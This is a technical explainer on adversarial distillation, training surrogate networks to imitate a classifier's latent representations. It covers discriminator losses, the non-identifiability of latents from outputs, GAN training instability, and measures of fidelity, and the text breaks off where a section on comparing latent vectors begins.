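# Adversarial distillation of a classifier's latent representations into a surrogate model

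## What a surrogate of a classifier's internal representation is

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers of images, text and sound are neural networks. Their behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts on training examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so people can learn little about why a network gave a certain answer by reading its weights. They can instead build and study a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the network. The network it stands in for is called the target classifier.

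Adversarial distillation is one way to train a surrogate. Distillation means training one model to reproduce what another computes. In adversarial distillation, a separate network called the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart, while the surrogate is trained to make that harder. Researchers can apply this method to a network's latent representation, the internal activations from which it computes its answer. They then aim for a surrogate that resembles the target in its internal activations as well as its answers.

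### A classifier in two parts

Any such network splits into two functions:

$$z = g(x), \qquad a = h(z)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $g$ is everything the network does up to a chosen layer, and $z$ is the latent representation, a list of activations. The read-out $h$ turns $z$ into class scores $a$, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

For example, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small classifier on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, so $x$ holds 784 numbers. The network has two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. If the cut is after the second hidden layer, $z$ holds 1,200 numbers, and the read-out $h(z) = Wz + b$ is a single linear layer that yields ten scores, one for each digit.

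The matrix $W$ reduces the 1,200 numbers in $z$ to ten scores. Because it has only ten rows, $z$ can move in at least 1,190 independent directions without changing any score. Classifiers with different internals can also behave identically. If $g(x)$ is replaced by $Ag(x)$ and $h(z)$ by $h(A^{-1}z)$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix other than the identity, the latent representations change but every score on every image stays the same. Two models can therefore agree on all their outputs and still have little in common internally, so reproducing a classifier's latent representation requires more than reproducing its outputs.

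Below, the subscripts $T$ and $S$ mark the target and the surrogate, so $g_T$ and $h_T$ belong to the target and $g_S$ and $h_S$ to the surrogate. In the distillation literature, the target is the teacher and the surrogate is the student, and Wang and Yoon (2020) use these terms throughout their survey, *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence*.

### Readable surrogates and surrogates that can be opened

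People build surrogates for two different reasons. Much of the work on explanation uses them to get a model that a person can read. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) defines a surrogate this way, as a simple statistical model that learns from data points labelled by the opaque system. Few forms count as readable. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists decision trees, rules and linear models. A network whose internal units stand for named parts or concepts has a similar purpose.

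Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes an early example from the mid-1990s, an algorithm called TREPAN that turns a neural network into a decision tree. TREPAN first uses the network to label the network's own training examples. It then grows the tree one node at a time, always splitting the node where a split is expected to most increase the tree's agreement with the network. Deep in the tree, few training examples remain to guide the next split, so TREPAN generates new ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node and uses the network to label them too. It considers at least 1,000 examples per split, and in the paper's experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes.

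The other kind of surrogate is an ordinary neural network. A digit classifier with 800 units per layer is no easier to interpret than one with 1,200, but the surrogate's owner can record its activations, trace which pixels changed a score, and switch units off to see the effect. None of this is possible with a target that runs on somebody else's server.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to explaining one model with another. Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and make the original redundant. This part of the argument applies to readable surrogates but much less to openable ones, since the builder of an openable surrogate wants an exact copy of the locked model.

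Rudin's other point, which applies to both, is that a surrogate may reproduce nearly all of a model's predictions while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may use no information about race beyond what age and criminal history already contain.

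### Distillation from scores

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă and colleagues used a large ensemble of models to score unlabelled data, then trained a single small network on those scores. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, report that small networks trained this way had a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters and were often as accurate. In their own version, they fitted the raw scores, or logits, by least squares.

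Hinton and colleagues then gave the method its usual form. A network normally converts its scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and they added a temperature $\tau$ to it:

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{\exp(a_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j/\tau)}$$

Ba and Caruana give the example of a target that assigns three classes the scores 10, 20 and 30. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995, and a surrogate trained on them will learn mostly from the last class and almost nothing from the other two. At $\tau = 20$ the probabilities are about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, which makes the order of the two less likely classes clear. That order can show, for instance, whether a particular handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7.

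The surrogate's training minimises a weighted sum of two terms,

$$L = \alpha\,H\big(y,\,p_S(1)\big) + \beta\,\tau^2\,H\big(p_T(\tau),\,p_S(\tau)\big)$$

where $y$ is the true label and $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed $p$ is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. The factor $\tau^2$ is there because the gradients of the softened term shrink as $1/\tau^2$. At high temperatures, if each model's scores average zero on each input, the gradient with respect to a surrogate score is close to $(a_{S,i} - a_{T,i})/(N\tau^2)$ for $N$ classes. That is the gradient of a squared difference of scores, so Ba and Caruana's least-squares fit is a limiting case.

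On MNIST, the 1,200-unit target network made 67 errors on the test images. An 800-unit network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when trained with the target's softened probabilities at $\tau = 20$. Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the surrogate's training images. The resulting surrogate was strongly biased against answering "3", but after they corrected that one bias value, it classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the target assigned to other digits.

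The label term suits compression better than explanation. A small network usually cannot match the softened probabilities exactly, and Hinton and colleagues found that erring towards the correct answer helps. But when the target classifier is wrong, the label term pulls the surrogate away from the classifier's output.

### Distillation from activations

Feature distillation applies the same idea to $z$. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, took the activations of a middle layer of the target and trained a middle layer of the surrogate to predict them. The two layers generally differ in width, so a further function $r$, the regressor, translates between them:

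$$L_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert\, g_T(x) - r\big(g_S(x)\big) \big\rVert^2$$

In the digit example, $r$ would turn 800 numbers into 1,200. Training first adjusts $r$ together with the surrogate's lower layers. The next stage discards $r$ and trains the whole surrogate by ordinary distillation on scores.

The regressor makes the loss usable, but because $r$ can stretch and mix the surrogate's activations, a low loss shows only that the target's activations can be predicted from them. The two networks' activations may still differ unit by unit, and the surrogate may hold further information that $r$ ignores. The experimenter also chooses which layers to match. Romero and colleagues' main surrogate for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, had 17 convolutional layers, and they matched its eleventh layer to the target's second.

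Matching activations can also bring a surrogate's outputs closer to the target's. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) compares score and feature distillation for four pairs of image networks on CIFAR-10. The surrogates trained on features matched the target's output probabilities more closely than those trained on scores, although feature distillation never used the target's scores.

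According to a recent review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), the success of feature matching depends on whether the matched quantities carry transferable information or artefacts of one particular teacher. That criterion is sound when the goal is a good small model, but a surrogate meant to explain the target also needs to reproduce the artefacts, because they are part of how the target works.

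### Black boxes and levels of access

Writers on explanation call an opaque model a "black box" in two senses. Rudin distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) similarly distinguishes internals that are known but not understandable from internals that are unknown. The digit classifier is a black box in the first sense even to the people who trained it, because they can print all 1,200 activations without learning how it works. If it were behind a web service that returned only scores or answers, it would also be a black box in the second sense.

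In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) distinguish full "white-box" access to a model from access through queries alone. This difference determines which methods are possible. For surrogates, it helps to divide query access further by what the model returns.

| Access level | What one digit image yields | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
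| Internal activations | 1,200 activations, ten scores, one answer | Feature distillation |
| Class scores | Ten scores, one answer | Distillation with a temperature |
| Final answers only | One answer | TREPAN, or any training on the target's labels |

The number of queries the target's owner permits also matters. TREPAN must query the target on inputs it generates itself, so a fixed file of past decisions would not be enough.

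A surrogate whose internals can be inspected is most useful when the researcher can't access the target's activations, but then no method can match them directly. With only the target's scores or answers, any internal similarity has to arise indirectly, and the matrix $A$ above shows that matching outputs don't guarantee it. When the activations are accessible, matching them is straightforward, but the researcher could also study the target itself, so the surrogate needs some other merit, such as a more readable form.

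### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial training in 2014 to produce realistic images. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. The other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of generated images and real photographs and estimates the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more. When training goes well, the generated images are hard to tell from real ones. In adversarial distillation, the surrogate replaces the generator, and the target's latent vectors or outputs replace the photographs.

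"Adversarial examples" are inputs with a small change, often one that no person would notice, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Guidotti and colleagues mention a tomato that is classified as a dog. "Adversarial" has a different meaning in "adversarial distillation". The two are easy to confuse because *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) uses distillation, without a discriminator, to protect a network against such changes.

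### Fidelity is not accuracy

A surrogate's accuracy is how often it agrees with the true labels, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, including on its mistakes. Craven and Shavlik already reported the two separately, and their figures show how far they can diverge. In one task, the models had to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network and the tree had similar accuracy on the test examples, at 90.6% and 87.6%, but they disagreed on 14.3% of them. With only two classes, exactly one of the models is right wherever they differ, so the tree must have been right on about 5.7% of the examples where the network was wrong, which is about 60% of the network's errors. Anyone who used the tree to find out why the network fails would therefore have found that the tree classifies most of those examples correctly.

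A surrogate that is more accurate than its target cannot be perfectly faithful to it. Romero and colleagues' surrogate scored 91.61% on CIFAR-10 and the target scored 90.18%, so the two gave different answers on at least 143 of the 10,000 test images.

Two models can agree on many inputs just because both are accurate, even if neither learned from the other. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) imagine three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The best model can agree with the worst on at most 60% of inputs, but must agree with the middle one on at least 70%.

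The experiments dropped the label term from the loss to separate the surrogate's agreement with the target from its accuracy. With enough training images, a surrogate of a small digit classifier with the same architecture reached over 99% agreement with its target. A surrogate of ResNet-56, a much deeper network, fell far short of that on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photograph, even though it also shared its target's architecture and so could in principle have matched the target exactly. Extra training images increased agreement with the target but made the surrogate less accurate.

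Later studies support this. In *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, agreement with the target stayed flat across all four pairs of networks while accuracy gains varied. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found no significant correlation between a distilled language model's performance on mathematical problems and its agreement with its teacher. A position paper, *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), argues that a retained score should no longer be the default evidence that distillation worked.

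Distillation brings a surrogate closer to its target, even where it leaves a gap. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) deals with classifiers of jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. Across 30 pairs of target and surrogate, distillation always reduced the divergence between their predicted probabilities, by more than half on average. On some jets, a surrogate trained without distillation did better than the target, and distillation pulled it towards the target's mistakes. This was a minor drawback for the physicists, since distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. Reproducing the target's mistakes would help somebody trying to explain the target, because those mistakes are often what needs explaining.

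## How a discriminator teaches one network to imitate another's representation

Hinton and colleagues' cross-entropy and Romero and colleagues' squared difference both measure the distance between two models with a formula fixed before training. In *Training Shallow and Thin Networks for Acceleration via Knowledge Distillation*, Xu, Hsu and Huang (2017) replaced part of the formula with a discriminator, which learns during training how the two models' outputs differ. They wanted a small, fast image classifier, not an explanation of the large one, and they applied the discriminator to class scores. The same method can be applied to latent representations with little change, and the difficulties they met arise there too.

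### A learned loss for class scores

Suppose the classes are dog, cat and car. For a photograph of a dog, one good classifier might output the probabilities (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another (0.8, 0.2, 0). Both classify the photograph correctly and reflect that a dog looks more like a cat than a car. Xu and colleagues argued that a small surrogate doesn't need to match either vector exactly, and may lack the capacity to. A fixed loss penalises any deviation from the target's output for that photograph, but a discriminator trained on many of the target's outputs could accept both vectors and still reject (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). Xu and colleagues also hoped to avoid tuning a temperature.

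The target was a residual network with 40 layers and 55.9 million parameters. The surrogate for the CIFAR photographs had 10 layers and 1.2 million parameters. The discriminator was a three-layer network that received one vector of scores at a time.

The plain version of this was slow and unstable. It was also flawed in principle, because a surrogate that always swapped cats and dogs could still produce nearly the same overall set of outputs as the target. Xu and colleagues therefore also made the discriminator predict each image's true class, and trained the surrogate to make that prediction correct. They also added an L1 term, the sum of absolute differences between the two models' scores on the same image. The table gives the surrogate's error rates on the test images.

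| Surrogate's training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 7.46% | 28.52% |
| Discriminator | 14.82% | 47.04% |
| True labels and discriminator | 6.56% | 27.27% |
| True labels and L1 | 6.44% | 26.66% |
| All three | 6.09% | 25.75% |

Hinton and colleagues' method, at its best temperature, gave errors of 6.94% and 27.06%. Training with the labels and the L1 term gave lower errors on both, even without a discriminator. Adding the discriminator lowered them by a further 0.35 and 0.91 points, so most of the gain over training on labels alone came from the L1 term, which compares scores image by image.

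These are error rates against the true labels, so they don't measure agreement with the target. The paper's closest thing to a fidelity test is a set of histograms for one CIFAR-100 class, in which the surrogate's predicted probabilities have a similar spread to the target's. The surrogate that swaps dogs and cats could also pass such a test.

### The training loop for latent representations

Other researchers soon applied the discriminator to internal activations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites ten works that do this and four that apply it to scores. The target's weights stay frozen throughout training.

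1. Draw a batch of $m$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$.
2. Run both networks to get $z_{T,i} = g_T(x_i)$ and $z_{S,i} = g_S(x_i)$. If the two layers differ in width, $g_S$ includes a trainable converter like Romero and colleagues' regressor.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the discriminator $D$ to increase $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \big[\log D(z_{T,i}) + \log(1 - D(z_{S,i}))\big]$. This moves $D$ towards 1 on the target's vectors and towards 0 on the surrogate's.
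4. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the surrogate to decrease $-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \log D(z_{S,i})$.
5. In the same update, add any other losses with chosen weights, such as cross-entropy on the true labels, distillation on scores, or a direct distance between $z_{S,i}$ and $z_{T,i}$.

In step 4, the loss is about 2.3 for a surrogate vector to which the discriminator assigns probability 0.1, and about 0.7 for one to which it assigns 0.5. Backpropagating this loss through the discriminator gives a direction of change for every activation in $z_S$, and then for every weight in the surrogate.

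Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, allowed several discriminator updates per round but used one in their experiments, the option that needs the least computation. In their original formula, the generator minimises $\log(1 - D)$. This function is almost flat early in training, when the discriminator confidently rejects nearly all of the generator's outputs, so they recommended the version in step 4.

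Both networks process the same inputs in step 2, but the sums in steps 3 and 4 treat each vector separately. Shuffling the surrogate's $m$ vectors would leave both sums unchanged. The discriminator therefore receives no information about which surrogate vector belongs with which target vector.

### What the discriminator measures

The original formula makes the theory simpler. The two networks pull one quantity in opposite directions:

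$$\min_{g_S}\,\max_{D}\; V = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(g_T(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1 - D(g_S(x))\big)\big]$$

Let $p_T(z)$ and $p_S(z)$ describe how often the target and the surrogate produce the vector $z$ across all inputs. If the discriminator outputs $d$ at some $z$, that point contributes $p_T(z)\log d + p_S(z)\log(1-d)$ to $V$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $p_T/d = p_S/(1-d)$, so the best possible discriminator is

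$$D^*(z) = \frac{p_T(z)}{p_T(z) + p_S(z)}$$

A vector that the target produces three times as often as the surrogate gets 0.75. Putting $D^*$ back into $V$ gives

$$V = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) - \log 4$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with their average $q = (p_T + p_S)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,q) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,q)$$

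Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The JSD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its maximum is $\log 2$, reached when they have no vector in common. The surrogate is therefore optimal when $p_S = p_T$, at which point the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and $V$ is $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for continuous distributions. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) extends the result to data that need not be continuous, including data made up of a few separate points.

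### Four inputs and two identical collections

For example, a target might have four equally common inputs and a latent representation that is a single number. Its read-out chooses a class by the sign of that number.

| Input | Target latent | Surrogate latent | Squared difference | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −2 | 1 | 9 | No |
| $x_2$ | −1 | −2 | 1 | Yes |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
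| $x_4$ | 2 | −1 | 9 | No |

Each network produces −2, −1, 1 and 2 once, so both distributions put probability ¼ on each value. $D^*$ is therefore ½ at all four values, and no discriminator could tell the two sets of outputs apart. The JSD is zero, so the surrogate has reached the optimum. Yet the mean squared error is 5, the correlation between the two columns is zero, and the signs agree on two of the four inputs, the rate expected by chance. A surrogate that returned 0 for every input would have half the squared error, although a discriminator could detect it immediately.

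There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four inputs, and all 24 are optimal. One of them is 2, 1, −1, −2, which gets every sign wrong, as in the dog-and-cat swap, and has a mean squared error of 10. Adding a loss on the target's answers would exclude it, but would still permit −1, −2, 2, 1, which gives every input the right class but the wrong latent.

In practice, latent vectors have many dimensions, and the ambiguity can then be continuous. If the distribution of the target's vectors is the same in every direction, a surrogate could rotate all of them by any angle and still match it. A trained network tends to give similar inputs similar latents, which restricts the possible arrangements, but the adversarial loss doesn't favor the correct one.

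*ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports the same failure in trained networks. The paper examines a method that adversarially trains one network to turn data into latent codes and another to turn codes back into data, without any correct pairs of data and code. On points in a plane that formed five clusters, the reconstructed points had the right overall shape, but individual points often returned to a different cluster from the one they started in.

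### Giving the discriminator the input

In distillation, the target normally supplies a latent vector for every input, so we can fix this problem by giving the discriminator the pair $(x, z)$ instead of $z$ alone. It then learns to tell $(x, g_T(x))$ from $(x, g_S(x))$. This conditional discriminator compares joint distributions of inputs and latents. In the example, the target produces the pair $(x_1, -2)$ and the surrogate produces $(x_1, 1)$. The two models have no pair in common, so a discriminator can now separate them perfectly.

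Li and colleagues proved that training of this kind reaches its optimum only when the generator's distribution of outputs for a given input equals the true one. A network without internal randomness yields exactly one $z$ for each $x$, so each of these distributions is concentrated at a single point, and two such distributions are equal only if their points are the same. At the optimum, therefore, $g_S(x) = g_T(x)$ on essentially every input that the training distribution can produce.

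The conditional loss has a weakness that follows from the same argument. For two deterministic networks, the JSD between the joint distributions is $\log 2$ times the proportion of inputs on which the latents differ at all. Moving the surrogate's latent for $x_1$ from 1 to −1.99 would cut the squared difference from 9 to 0.0001 but leave the ideal adversarial loss unchanged. Actual discriminators are finite networks trained for a few steps at a time, and the surrogate learns from them because their output usually changes gradually between the two points.

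In *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (2016), Isola, Zhu and colleagues trained a generator to turn maps of labelled regions ("road", "car") into street photographs. They then ran a separate recognition network on the results and measured the fraction of pixels that it labelled as intended. With a discriminator that received only the photograph, the generator produced nearly the same picture for every map and scored 0.22. A conditional discriminator, which also received the map, raised the score to 0.57. Conditioning added little once a pointwise L1 loss tied each output to its input, as the score was then 0.64 with the unconditional discriminator and 0.66 with the conditional one.

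Xu and colleagues also tried conditioning the discriminator by giving it the image, the true label or the target's scores as an extra input. They found that it came to ignore all of them, so they turned to the L1 term. Other designs keep the extra input. *Graph Flow* (2022), which distills networks that outline structures in medical images, joins the image to the predicted outline before discrimination. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes SDXL-Lightning, a fast image generator whose discriminator receives the noisy starting state during distillation but not during later fine-tuning.

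### Why not simply regress?

If the aim is $g_S(x) = g_T(x)$, squared error has the same optimum as the adversarial loss. It needs no discriminator, and its gradient shrinks smoothly as the surrogate gets closer. Researchers have given several reasons for using a discriminator anyway.

Xu and colleagues used a discriminator mainly because the two networks had unequal capacity. If a small surrogate cannot tell $x_1$ from $x_4$, whose target latents are −2 and 2, regression gives both inputs the average, 0, which the target never produces. A discriminator would reject 0 and push the surrogate towards a typical value, perhaps −2 for both. That output looks more like the target's, but it raises the mean squared error on the two inputs from 4 to 8 and places $x_4$ firmly in the wrong class. This may be worthwhile for compression, but 0 is more useful for explaining the target because it at least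 shows where the surrogate has failed. Similarly, if the target output 0.7 for the dog photograph, 0.8 misrepresents the target even if it is a sensible answer.

The measured advantage for small surrogates is also uneven. On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues' full method beat ordinary distillation by 0.64 points with the smallest surrogate, which has 0.3 million parameters, by 1.41 points with one of 1.2 million, and by 0.47 points with one of 7.4 million. All these comparisons include the L1 term.

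Another reason to use a discriminator is that the target representation can change during training. In *Feature-map-level Online Adversarial Knowledge Distillation*, Chung, Park and colleagues (2020) trained networks to imitate each other simultaneously, so the vectors each network had to match changed at every step. A frozen target classifier doesn't pose this problem.

Missing pairs are a much stronger reason to use a discriminator. A researcher might have the target's latent vectors but not the inputs that produced them, which leaves nothing to regress on. The four-input ambiguity then applies in full. Li and colleagues found that two methods trained without pairs settled on very different pairings at different points in training. Cycle consistency, which requires a point mapped across and back to return to its start, favours one-to-one pairings but doesn't identify the correct one. A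 few true pairs help a great deal. In a task that matched images of cars across viewing angles, supplying 1% of the pairs gave significantly higher accuracy than either unpaired method.

The last reason is that a good loss may be hard to write down. Isola and colleagues point out that squared error makes generated photographs blurry because it averages over all the plausible pictures, and nobody has a simple formula for whether a picture looks real. A classifier, by contrast, has one correct latent vector for each input, but it is hard to specify which differences between latent vectors matter.

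In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the target could recognise unfamiliar kinds of network traffic by measuring distances in its last hidden layer. A surrogate trained to reproduce the similarities between the target's latent vectors acquired less of this ability than one trained on the target's scores. The paper attributes this to the similarity loss, which let the surrogate rotate and rescale its latent space, while the detector depended on distances that such changes alter. The comparison used one loss weight and one starting date, so it doesn't count against feature matching in general, but it shows that a plausible latent loss can fail to capture the property of interest.

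A discriminator might find such a property without anyone specifying it, but it might equally rely on some trivial difference, and its user can't easily tell which. Xu and colleagues also concede that they had replaced the work of designing a loss with that of designing a discriminator, though they found the results less sensitive to the discriminator's design than to the temperature. Still, adding a fourth layer to the discriminator raised the CIFAR-100 error from 25.75% to 27.42%, which is worse than keeping the L1 term and using no discriminator.

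When a frozen target's activations are available on known inputs, regression is the sensible main loss and a discriminator is at most a supplement. The adversarial method is most useful when the activations are not paired with inputs, but it then needs other information about which vector belongs to which input.

### When only the scores are visible

This assumes that the researcher can record $z_T$. If the target returns only scores, the discriminator can compare only those. Even if the scores match perfectly, the surrogate's latents can still differ from the target's by the change of coordinates described earlier, since $Wz = (WA^{-1})(Az)$ for any invertible matrix $A$. In the four-input example, suppose the score is $z$. A surrogate with latents −4, −2, 2, 4 and a read-out weight of ½ returns the same scores as the target, although its latents are twice as large.

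This ambiguity is fairly mild, because multiplying by $A^{-1}$ recovers the original latents, but it means that two networks rarely use the same coordinates. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) therefore treats the target's representation as a class of equivalent ones. When the two networks differ in width, a loss on features requires aligning the features first, but a loss on scores doesn't, because both models score the same list of classes.

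The other ambiguity arises because $W$ discards information. If $n(x)$ is any function of the input with $W n(x) = 0$, then $z$ and $z + n(x)$ give identical scores. The target might encode the thickness of the pen stroke along one of the digit classifier's many free directions while the surrogate encodes nothing there, or the reverse. No number of queries would reveal the difference, because $W$ maps it to zero. A researcher who found stroke thickness in the surrogate's latent representation would still not know whether the target represents it.

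Under some conditions, a model's outputs do determine its latents. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem for models that compute each class's score as the dot product of a latent vector and that class's read-out vector. If two such models give equal probabilities on every input, their latents are equal up to an invertible linear map. The theorem requires both the latents and the differences between read-out vectors to span the latent space, so there must be more classes than latent dimensions. Language models easily have enough classes. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer latent dimensions. The outputs of a classifier with ten digit classes could determine at most nine latent dimensions.

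The theorem also requires the two models' outputs to be exactly equal, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that near-equality isn't enough. They start with a model whose latents form one cluster per class, then build a second model by rearranging the clusters and moving the read-out vectors with them, so that each cluster is still closest in angle to its own read-out vector. As the read-out vectors get longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same class, and the KL divergence between their outputs falls towards zero. The latents don't change as this happens, and for some rearrangements no linear map takes one set to the other. Nielsen and colleagues also report CIFAR-10 classifiers that performed about equally well but had substantially different latents, apparently for a similar reason.

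*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) concludes that minimising the KL divergence as the distillation loss puts no significant bound on how far the surrogate's latents can be from the target's, and recommends minimising a distance between logits instead. Xu and colleagues' L1 term is a loss of this kind, although they chose it for accuracy. Even if the logits match exactly, the latents can still differ in any direction that $W$ maps to zero.

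### Unstable training and collapse

The existence of an optimum at $p_S = p_T$ doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Goodfellow and colleagues' convergence proof assumes that each step adjusts the surrogate's distribution directly. As Goodfellow acknowledges in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), the proof doesn't apply to real training, which adjusts the weights of neural networks instead.

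Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, identified a deeper problem, which arises because a network's outputs can't fill more dimensions than its inputs have. The digit images have 784 pixels, so each network's latent vectors lie on a surface of at most 784 dimensions inside a 1,200-dimensional space. The target's and surrogate's surfaces overlap almost nowhere unless they line up exactly, which is very unlikely. A discriminator can then separate the two sets of vectors perfectly, and the JSD stays at $\log 2$ however close the surfaces are. This perfect discriminator is flat around nearly every vector, so the surrogate gets no gradient.

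"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it, and then trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. Within 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient under the original loss had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. Under the $-\log D$ loss, the gradient grew and became noisier, and the resulting updates made the images worse. The practitioner therefore has to keep the discriminator accurate enough to guide the generator, but not so accurate that the gradient vanishes.

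The $-\log D$ loss also encourages the surrogate to leave out parts of the target's distribution. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with an optimal discriminator, its gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$. The KL term heavily penalises the surrogate for producing vectors that the target never would, but hardly penalises it for omitting vectors that the target does produce. The result is mode collapse, in which a generator covers only part of the distribution or, at worst, returns nearly the same output for every input. A surrogate could reproduce the latents of common inputs convincingly but produce nothing like those of a rare class. Varied inputs do not protect a surrogate from this, since Isola and colleagues' generator received a different map each time and still collapsed.

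Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to the vectors before the discriminator receives them, which blurs the two surfaces until they overlap. They also discussed the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one distribution's mass must move to form the other. It falls steadily as the surfaces approach each other, so it avoids the flat gradient. But it doesn't help with pairing, because the Wasserstein distance between the two collections in the four-input example is zero.

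*Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) uses noise in this way for image generators. It adds noise to the surrogate's output before passing it to one of two discriminators, which starts as a copy of the target. Both discriminators are made strong to help the surrogate find more of the target's modes. Before the final stage, the method pre-trains the surrogate adversarially on noise-image pairs generated by the target, which gives it a better starting point.

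Xu and colleagues found training slow and unstable even with a Wasserstein loss, and steadied it by adding the task of predicting each image's true class. For a surrogate meant to explain its target, this has the same drawback as the label term in ordinary distillation, because it rewards the surrogate for being right where the target is wrong. Using the class the target predicts as the label would avoid this and keep the alignment between classes.

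## How fidelity is measured and what each measure misses

A low adversarial loss after training doesn't show how closely the surrogate matches its target, since all 24 arrangements in the four-input example reach the optimum. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the models reach them, and describes internal fidelity as notably hard to assess. A common check compares how the two models rank the input features by importance, which is a form of attribution fidelity. With neural networks, a researcher can also compare the latent representations directly, but the formulas for doing so often give conflicting results.

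### Agreement on outputs

The simplest measure is top-1 agreement, the fraction of $n$ test inputs on which both models choose the same class:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_T(x_i) = \hat y_S(x_i)\big]$$

It works even when the target returns only final answers, but it ignores how confident either model is. If the target returns probabilities, the researcher can average the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead:

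$$\text{divergence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} p_T(j \mid x_i)\,\log\frac{p_T(j \mid x_i)}{p_S(j \mid x_i)}$$

Label agreement and KL divergence can conflict. Suppose the target gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and the surrogate gives the reverse. Their predicted labels differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the target gives "cat" 0.99 and the surrogate gives it 0.51, the labels match, but the divergence is 0.62. The divergence also weights each class by the target's probability, so errors on classes the target rates as unlikely barely affect it. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, the surrogate learned about the 3s missing from its training data through those small probabilities.

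Neither measure involves the latent representations, and as Nielsen and colleagues proved, the divergence can approach zero while the latents stay far apart.

### Comparing latent vectors

In the remaining formulas, each row of the matrix $Z_T$ is the target's latent vector for one input, and the matching row of $Z_S$ is the surrogate's latent vector for the same input. Both matrices are centered by subtracting each column's mean.

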